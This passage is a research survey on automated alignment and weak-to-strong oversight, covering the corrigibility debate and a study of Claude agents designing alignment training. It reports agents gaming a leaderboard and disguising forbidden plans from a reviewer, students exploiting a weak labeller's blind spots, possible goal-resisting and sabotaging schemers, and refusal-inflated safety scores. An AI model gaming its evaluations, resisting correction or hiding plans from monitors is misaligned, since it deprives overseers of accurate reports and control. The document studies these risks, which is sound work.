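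A common remedy for one judge's biases is to use several judges, but this works only as far as their mistakes differ. Suppose two labellers are right on shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

If the observed share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, the overlap beyond chance is

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

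$k$ is 0 if the two labellers' mistakes are independent and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. Goel and colleagues use a more general measure that also accounts for the models' probabilities and whether they choose the same wrong option. It reduces to $k$ when there are two options and each model simply picks one.

Suppose three labellers are each right on 85% of pairs, and any two of them are both right or both wrong on 87%. If their mistakes were independent, that second figure would be 74.5%, so $k$ is about 0.5. As calculated earlier, a majority vote would be right on 94% of pairs with independent mistakes. But suppose the labellers overlap because all three give the same verdict on a random half of the pairs and judge independently on the other half. The majority is then right on only 89%. Even with an unlimited number of such labellers, the majority would be right on at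 most 92.5%, because adding labellers does not improve accuracy on the half where they all give the same verdict.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard. They grouped the models by accuracy and measured how similar each was to models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Those models are now old, but if the trend has continued, panels of the best current models would correct fewer of one another's mistakes than one would expect from their accuracy.

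Shared mistakes matter for training too. In weak-to-strong experiments with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to the labeller. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between labeller and student. Students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training, 82.5% after training on the weaker models' labels and 86.3% after training on correct labels. The labellers averaged 79.2%.

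Some of the gain came from information that the labeller had and the student lacked. On questions that the labeller got right and a student trained on correct labels got wrong, a student trained on the labeller's labels was right 42.2% of the time. This is a reason to choose a labeller from a different model family, although the experiments show only a correlation, because none of them made a labeller less similar to its student while keeping the labeller's ability the same.

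### Traits that pass through neutral-looking data

A labeller can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short sequences of numbers. A student that starts from the same base model trains on the numbers and picks up the preference, even if every mention of the animal is filtered out.

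Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original explanation, which depends on shared starting weights. A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training data change with the weights. The outputs of the two models then differ by about $J\Delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own difference is

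$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0$$

The student can't move away from the teacher, even if the training data are only numbers. But if the two models start from unrelated weights, $\Delta$ is large and the approximation no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when they tested independently initialised models.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer can happen without shared starting weights, but is far weaker. They trained many students from Pythia, a family of small open models, with different training settings. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median rise in probability in those runs.

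| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when training adjusts all of a model's weights instead of only the small added set used in LoRA. But Tang and colleagues observed the effect in Pythia when training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

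Preference labels can also pass traits to a student model, even when the student writes all the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy scored each sequence by how much more likely the sequence became when that copy was told it loved cats. The highest- and lowest-scoring sequences formed a pair for DPO. Training raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and training on the reversed labels lowered it by 7.9. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. The result for pandas was weak, however. The scoring also subtracted a neutral judge's score to isolate the bias, which a real labelling system would not do.

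*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed that subtraction and used the judge's full score as the reward in a standard form of reinforcement learning. It tested 48 combinations of student, text, animals and ways of giving the judge its preference, and established transfer in 17. The effects were small, and in several of these cases the animals the student named didn't measurably change. When the judge favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, however, the student's answers did take on undesirable traits.

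A labeller from another model family seems to be the best available remedy. When Kim and Choi used a judge from the other student's family, they detected no transfer. Transfer between families is still possible, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text. Checking the training data by eye is unlikely to help, because the sequences look the same whichever animal the judge prefers. A model that labels for itself or for its own copy necessarily shares the student's starting weights.

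### When the preferences change

A reward model may do well on data like its training data but fail on other data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), Le, Cao and colleagues tested this with three preference datasets on helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three on harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained an 8-billion-parameter student with the same weak-to-strong procedure as Burns and colleagues, then tested it on that dataset and the other two in its category.

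On the original dataset, plainly trained students outscored their labellers in 9 of 12 cases and averaged only 1.0 percentage point below the ceiling set by correct labels. On the other datasets, they were 6.4 points behind. Weak labels accounted for 1.15 points of that gap. The change of dataset caused the other 5.2 points, which remained when students trained on correct labels.

The students also outscored their labellers on both sets of data. Averaged across the reported results, their lead was 1.2 points on the original datasets and 2.4 points on the others, where they scored higher in 22 of 24 tests. The labellers' accuracy presumably fell on the other datasets too. For plain training, the study therefore gives more reason to worry about narrow preference data than about who labels it.

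Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers had helped a lot on language tasks in 2023, but here it reduced the part due to weak labels only from 1.15 to 1.05 points. The researchers' own method, which penalises the student for moving its internal representations of answers away from those of the pretrained model, reduced it to 0.23 points. The method didn't work everywhere, though, and a Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its labeller on Anthropic Helpful.

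The labeller may also have to label data unlike anything it was trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures and had it label pictures with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the student performed worse than the labeller.

One remedy uses several weak labellers. The student first learns from examples on which all of them agree, and training then adjusts how much weight each labeller gets. In one test, labellers trained on helpfulness labelled pairs about harmlessness, and the method improved on the best alternative by 33%. In most cases it gave the most weight to the most accurate labeller, even though it had no correct labels to compare them against. But the labellers in the basic version differ only in their random starting points. If they all favoured flattering answers,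 the student would learn to flatter from the first examples it was trained on.

### Good behaviour only where the labeller can judge

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, tested whether conflicting goals lead to the weak-to-strong deception mentioned earlier. They trained one student only on a weak model's harmlessness labels, and a second on the same labels plus a competing goal. In one version, the competing goal directly rewarded the student's harmful choices. In a more realistic version, it came from 4,000 correct helpfulness labels.

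The researchers then found the test pairs that the first student judged correctly and the second got wrong. They counted a pair as known to a model if the model, after training on correct labels, gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. The *deception score* is the share of the pairs they found that were known to the strong model but not to the weak one.

The scores for reward models from the GPT-2 and OPT families were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest labeller. The scores rose as the capability gap widened. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in policies trained with DPO and a related method, and in further tests with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

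A high score doesn't by itself show that the student was exploiting its labeller. If 30% of all test pairs were ones that the student could answer correctly and the labeller could not, a student that lost correct answers at random would score 0.3. A more capable student could answer more such pairs, so its score would be higher even without exploitation. For one labeller, Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the share of such pairs, though each result came from a single training run.

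Another explanation does not require the student to be aware of what the labeller knows. The weak model's labels are least informative where its confidence is low, so a competing goal can most easily outweigh them there. This would also explain why keeping only the labels that were both correct and confident did not improve the deception scores. Such a filter leaves the student with no harmlessness labels on the kind of pair that is hard for the labeller. Training through a model of intermediate size, which can judge some of those pairs, lowered the scores consistently, though not by enough to solve the problem.

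A labeller with goals of its own could also make mistakes on purpose, which models of labelling noise do not cover.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (April 2026), Osooli, Batool and colleagues looked for a way to warn developers of such failures. They tested four training methods on two datasets with Llama models, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for the labeller and either one for the student. They measured *blind-spot deception*, the share of the student's errors in which the student gave the right answer a probability below 25% while the labeller gave that answer a probability between 25% and 75%. Despite its name, the measure is not evidence that the student intended to deceive.

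The variance of the student's confidence best predicted blind-spot deception, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings and 0.89 without the most extreme one. The overlap between the student's and labeller's scores was a weaker predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.60. In the most extreme setting, where both models had gone through reinforcement learning, 46% of the student's errors on PKU-SafeRLHF fell in the labeller's blind spots.

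Part of this link is built into the measure. A student whose probabilities all lie close to 50% has little variance and can't make any confident errors. In the settings with the least variance, the standard deviation was about 0.12, so a probability below 25% would be unusual. High variance is therefore a reason to check for confident errors, but it doesn't show whether those errors are in the labeller's blind spots. On the other dataset, HH-RLHF, the setting with the most variance scored 0.07, lower than the 0.16 of a setting with less variance.

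The study also derives a limit on the student's error that doesn't need the convexity assumption behind the earlier misfit bound. With $d(w,t)$ as the labeller's error and $d(s,w)$ as the misfit, it is

$$d(s,t)\le\left(\sqrt{d(w,t)}+\sqrt{d(s,w)}\right)^2$$

With the numbers from the earlier example, this allows the student an error of up to 0.53, where the misfit bound allowed only 0.12.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect reward

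Even a reward model that rarely makes mistakes can cause harm if optimization is strong enough, because training favors the answers with the highest scores. Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer 79.9% of the time, a good one 20% and an empty but flattering one 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the flattering answer a 3. The table shows the exact solution to the training objective as the penalty for moving away from the reference policy weakens.

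| Penalty $\beta$ | Flattering answers | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 1/2 | 15% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 63% | 2.19 | −0.32 |

At first, most of the gain comes from the good answer. Later, most of it comes from the flattering answer, and true quality falls while the score keeps rising, an effect called *over-optimisation*.

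Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so that they could track the true reward throughout training. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on factors such as the size of the learned reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The whole gain is lost at $d=e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start.

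Larger policies gained less from the training, and their true reward peaked at about the same distance from the starting model, so using a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem. A KL penalty raised the learned reward model's score at a given distance but didn't measurably raise the true reward.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and similar methods. The same formula fitted well. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that researchers have often taken the reward model as given, without asking how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data.

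More labels would help with only part of this problem. In the 2022 experiments, the gold model defined the true reward, so extra labels made the learned reward more accurate. Extra labels from a language model instead bring the learned reward closer to that model's judgement. If that model overrates flattery, training can still go past the point where people would prefer an earlier version of the trained model.

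Developers can find that point by having people label the policy's latest answers, provided those people don't share the bias. The timing of the checks matters because, in the example above, only 1 answer in 1,000 is flattering before training. A random check of 300 answers at that stage would miss the flaw about 74% of the time. By the time $\beta$ is down to 1/2, 15% of answers are flattering, and more than 99% of random checks of 30 answers would include at least one. True quality is then still close to its peak, so developers could stop before most of the damage.

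## When the model designs the alignment training

In most of the work described so far, people decided what to train for and how, and the model supplied labels. A partly aligned model could also take over from people in diagnosing what is wrong with a model, writing training data and choosing a method. The Claude agents that searched for better weak-to-strong methods did some of this. If a model does this well enough, alignment might keep improving with few new human labels.

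### A model aligned well enough to help

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made an early argument for this hope in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls a system *corrigible* if it helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control of it. A corrigible system also helps ensure that later systems do the same.

Christiano argues that most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences would persist. A corrigible agent would instead build successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may understand those preferences only roughly, but it can still recognize that the overseer would want it to understand them better. Many slightly different starting points should therefore lead towards good alignment, and Christiano calls this set of starting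 points a broad *basin of attraction*. He compares the situation to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

A model that accepts correction only because it believes its goals match people's has a reason to resist as soon as it notices a difference. Christiano instead has in mind a model that accepts correction because people want it to. He admits that his argument is informal, that some small changes could still push a system out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned in training could fail in unfamiliar situations.

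In 2022, Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a model capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. He saw this as a more practical goal than working out how to align every future system, which people may not be able to do. The model would not need to be fully aligned. It could leave out some of the information it had, for example, and still be useful. Leike also expected people to find it easier to recognise a good research idea than to come up with one. Self-training relies on a similar difference, the generation-verification gap.

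In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) adopts this goal and sets the standard at the level of the best human experts. He argues that building a model that meets this standard is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence (a system far more capable than people), and is probably much easier. People would not have to hand over the research to such a model, because they could still check its work and step in when they found a problem.

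### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on three premises: the model can detect the flaws in itself or in the model it is training, it will try to get them fixed, and each round of training leaves the next model at least as willing and able to help.

Suppose a model has 100 flaws and can detect all of them. Each round of training fixes 30% of the flaws and introduces 3 new ones. The total falls towards 10, where each round fixes as many flaws as it introduces. The basin is broad because a model that started with 200 flaws would approach the same level.

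Suppose the model can't recognise one in ten of the new flaws. The flaws it can recognise settle at 9, but nothing removes the others, and after 100 rounds there are about 30 of them. Anyone who relied on the model's reports would see only the 9. If the model no longer tries to fix its flaws, or no longer can, the share removed each round drops from 30% to zero and the total grows by 3 every round.

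*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* gives the model a smaller part in the process. It treats the basin as an abstract description of engineers testing a system, working out what is wrong and designing a fix. Corrigibility matters because systems without it generally have a reason to interfere with this work. On this view, a flaw gets fixed only if the engineers' tests reveal it.

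### Agents that worked on ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 design alignment training for small open models. The agents worked on one alignment failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, power seeking, reward hacking, privacy violations, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request.

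For each failure, four agents running a smaller Claude model first surveyed the published research. Five Opus 4.8 agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each iteration, an agent looked at the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how well it worked. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code against the rules, which banned benchmark data and answers from Claude or any model larger than the one being trained. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and the result went onto a shared leaderboard.

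The score for each failure came from three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 40%, where an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

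According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Deception was one such failure. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, correctly names the capital of Australia when asked. But if a document in the prompt claims that the capital is Sydney and the user asks the model to continue the text, it often goes along with the false claim. The winning method collected the model's answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also used pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it read.

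This method closed 82% of the gap without any new human labels or a stronger model to copy. The model already had the right answers, and training taught it to use them in more situations. About three-quarters of the methods the agents proposed also used the trained model's own output.

Chen and colleagues repeated that search with different restrictions on what the agents could change, and ran each version once. The choice of training method mattered more than the choice of data, at least for sycophancy.

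| What the agents could use | Sycophancy gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitation of example answers, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training towards a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method and data | 26.4% |

Training a model towards a frozen copy of itself can reduce sycophancy if the copy sees the question without the user's opinion. The model sees the opinion too, but learns to answer more like the copy. The best method also altered the copy's internal representations to make it less sycophantic, which gave the model better answers to learn from. Researchers normally choose the training objective, which can't be done with preference labels.

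### Tests the agents had not seen

The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, so the winning score was partly luck. If 150 equally good methods were each tested on 200 questions and got about half of them right, the best score would typically be about 9 percentage points above the methods' true accuracy. Combining several benchmarks reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the method at the top of the leaderboard improved on the untrained model. They then tested one of the leading methods for each failure with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model tries to draw out bad behaviour in conversation and a judge rates the worst of that behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. The same methods also improved models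 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the agents' own benchmarks. But the researchers chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the visible ones. To pass, for instance, a method that stopped a model from lying under pressure did not also have to stop it from lying when told to. The tests show that the fixes work on new examples of a known failure, but not whether they help with other failures.

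The top method on the leaderboard also had little benefit over one from the middle. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. The middle method lowered this to 5.4 and the top method to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. The benchmarks may no longer have been a useful guide to improvement by then, or such small models may have been unable to improve further.

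Anthropic's claim that the fixes worked without degrading the models' capabilities is too generous. The study rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear drop in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, and with 200 test prompts, a 10-point drop in instruction following could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. No single drop was statistically clear, but a drop in all ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

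In two week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger. To guard against excessive refusals, the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model. On the smaller model, this rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections, and the highest-scoring version it excluded had more than twice the winner's score. Without the rule, the search would have picked a model that looked much safer largely because it refused more.

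### How human researchers' ideas compared

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and the proposals covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

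The comparison favours the agents, because they could test a method, see its score and try again, while the people never saw a result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability checks with a score above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so a proposal that scores zero on one benchmark scores zero overall, and a single trial run might have revealed the problem. The researchers acknowledge the agents' advantage and see the result as a reason to divide the work, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

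Like the agents' winning method, the best human idea for reducing deception trained the model to give its own honest answers under pressure, but it concentrated on the prompts where the model gave in. The researchers ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, and the two groups did about equally well. So the agents' advantage probably came from testing many variations quickly rather than from better first ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of training the models, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

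### A weaker Claude model trains a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model designed training for much weaker ones. Developers who want to align a new generation of models would often have to use a weaker model to design training for a stronger one. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 design training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general capability index (158 to 156). The early version had received some supervised training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

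Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. It worked on all ten failures together, with Petri scores as its target. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures clearly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the trained model more likely to notice that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

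For comparison, the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, and Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. These figures overstate the saving, because those datasets had to teach general helpfulness as well as safety, while the 2,400 examples built on a model that was already partly aligned. Chen and colleagues warn that they mitigated and measured only the ten chosen failures, so the result doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the kind of audit that produced the final scores, so the 65% lacks the independent check that the hidden benchmarks provided in the main experiments.

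Even so, the run is evidence that a slightly weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one, once people have identified the problem and supplied a way to measure it.

### What people still supplied

People chose the ten failures and described each one for the agents as a specific behaviour to fix. They also chose the benchmarks, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before accepting it. They decided which capabilities a method had to preserve and set the limits on refusals.

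The agents also drew on earlier human work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique. Across all the failures, 88% of methods used existing public datasets, some of which, such as BeaverTails, contain human preference labels.

The benchmarks were the most important human contribution. To test how much depended on them, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also achieved almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

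A human label is more useful in a benchmark than in a training set, because every method the agents try can be scored on the same few hundred questions. But a mistake in those questions also affects every method. In this study, people decided what to test instead of labelling answers. That requires fewer judgements, but they have to be better.

### Research that is hard to check

Much alignment research has no benchmark that gives a clear score. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue that this could make automated alignment research misleading even if the agents have no hidden goals. They published the paper in May 2026, before the study of the ten failures.

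In one plan, each generation of agents helps to align the next. At every step, developers need an overall estimate of the chance that the new model is covertly pursuing a goal of its own. This requires judging, for example, how well a laboratory honesty test predicts whether the model will be honest when it would gain by lying. Experts can disagree about such questions, and human judgement may be wrong about them in a consistent direction. An agent trained on people's approval would learn to produce research that looks right to people, so its remaining mistakes would tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. This casts doubt on whether the model can see the flaws, and equally on whether the people checking it can.

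Combining results is another source of error. Suppose developers initially think a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Ten studies then come out in the model's favour, and each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass as often as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

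Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, just as model judges share errors. They can produce far more studies than people can, so the evidence may look overwhelming even if most of it repeats the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see it.

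Human researchers also make mistakes, and in most sciences later experiments expose them. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, after experiments and a better theory counted against it. But if developers release a dangerous model because of an overconfident safety estimate, they may discover the mistake too late.

Carlsmith takes the same problem seriously but is more optimistic. He separates research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking about it. People can check much of alignment research by experiment, and they have a good record of judging such work in other sciences. He proposes automating this experimental work first, then using it to improve the methods for checking everything else. For instance, researchers could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder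 ones that they can still check, which would give some evidence about how it does on problems they can't. Checking the work should also be easier than judging the output of a superintelligence, because the goal is only to match the best human experts.

The study of the ten failures supports the first part of this plan, since its agents worked on problems with clear scores, but it offers little evidence on conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues also point out problems with relying on easier tasks. A model that learns to predict the results of an unreliable honesty test will reproduce the test's errors, and researchers can't confirm that the skill carries over to the real task without some way of judging the real task.

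Some of this can be tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the right conclusions are known. Researchers could also measure how well non-experts, with an agent's help, judge questions that only experts can judge unaided. For failures that have no benchmark yet, Chen and colleagues propose training a model on past model generations to forecast which new failures the next generation will have. The forecast would help with failures that resemble earlier ones, but it could easily miss a new kind of failure.

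*The limits of corrigibility* makes a related objection to Christiano's argument. It claims that, outside a few simple cases, a strongly corrigible system has to work out what people value, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and long-term. A model can predict that people want the off switch to work with little information about them, but it is harder to determine whether a persuasive explanation informs a user or manipulates them. A model that distinguishes these poorly wouldn't identify its own manipulation as a flaw. Christiano thinks that predicting whether people would object to being misled is fairly easy and that more capable models will get better at it. His view is plausible for plain deception but less so for influence that people disagree about.

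### A model that does not want correction

A model that sees its flaws clearly may still not want them fixed. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that many partly learned goals give an AI system a reason to avoid further changes to them. For example, a system that wants to maximise sales would expect to sell less after developers retrained it to care about customers. The paper proposes a way to modify nearly any goal so that the system accepts updates to it and performs no worse.

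Carlsmith considers models that scheme to gain power. Such a model might sabotage the research it does or hold back good ideas. People checking its work would then have to catch deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes. A code review that finds ordinary bugs, for example, can miss one that an employee hid on purpose.

In the August study, a monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and one agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the monitor was itself Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots, and Anthropic notes that it worked partly because the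 agents' intentions still tend to appear in their reasoning. The agents were trying to raise a score, not resist alignment, so the low rate is weak evidence of how a model that wanted to avoid correction would behave.

One reply is to rely less on the model's willingness to cooperate. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends safeguards that let developers notice a misaligned model and correct course, even if nobody knows how to align it in the first place. This approach works only as long as the safeguards detect the problem.

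### Whether the willingness lasts

Even a model that sees its flaws and wants them fixed might train a successor that doesn't. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it is intelligent enough to reconsider the principle behind its behaviour. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, so it wouldn't be a separate rule for the system to reinterpret.

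Small steps between generations might help, because each model would have to judge only a slightly more capable one. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that each generation's safety estimate depends on work by the previous generation. If each step had a 2% chance of an undetected failure, independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 20 steps would be about 33%. Christiano's argument assumes that later generations repair most such failures, which they can do only if the failures haven't made them less able or less likely to look for problems.

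The agents could test hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train. But Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. Testing for those failures would take much longer, while capability research would still get quick feedback. A model could then fail to keep up with its successors' alignment problems, even if it remained willing to help.

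No experiment described here went beyond one generation, since the models that the Claude agents trained did not design training for other models. In a direct test, people would plant flaws in the first model without telling it, then have each model design the next one's training for several generations. If the number of planted flaws fell with each generation, it would be evidence for a basin of attraction. But if only the flaws measured by the agents' benchmarks disappeared, the improvement would be coming from the people who chose those benchmarks.
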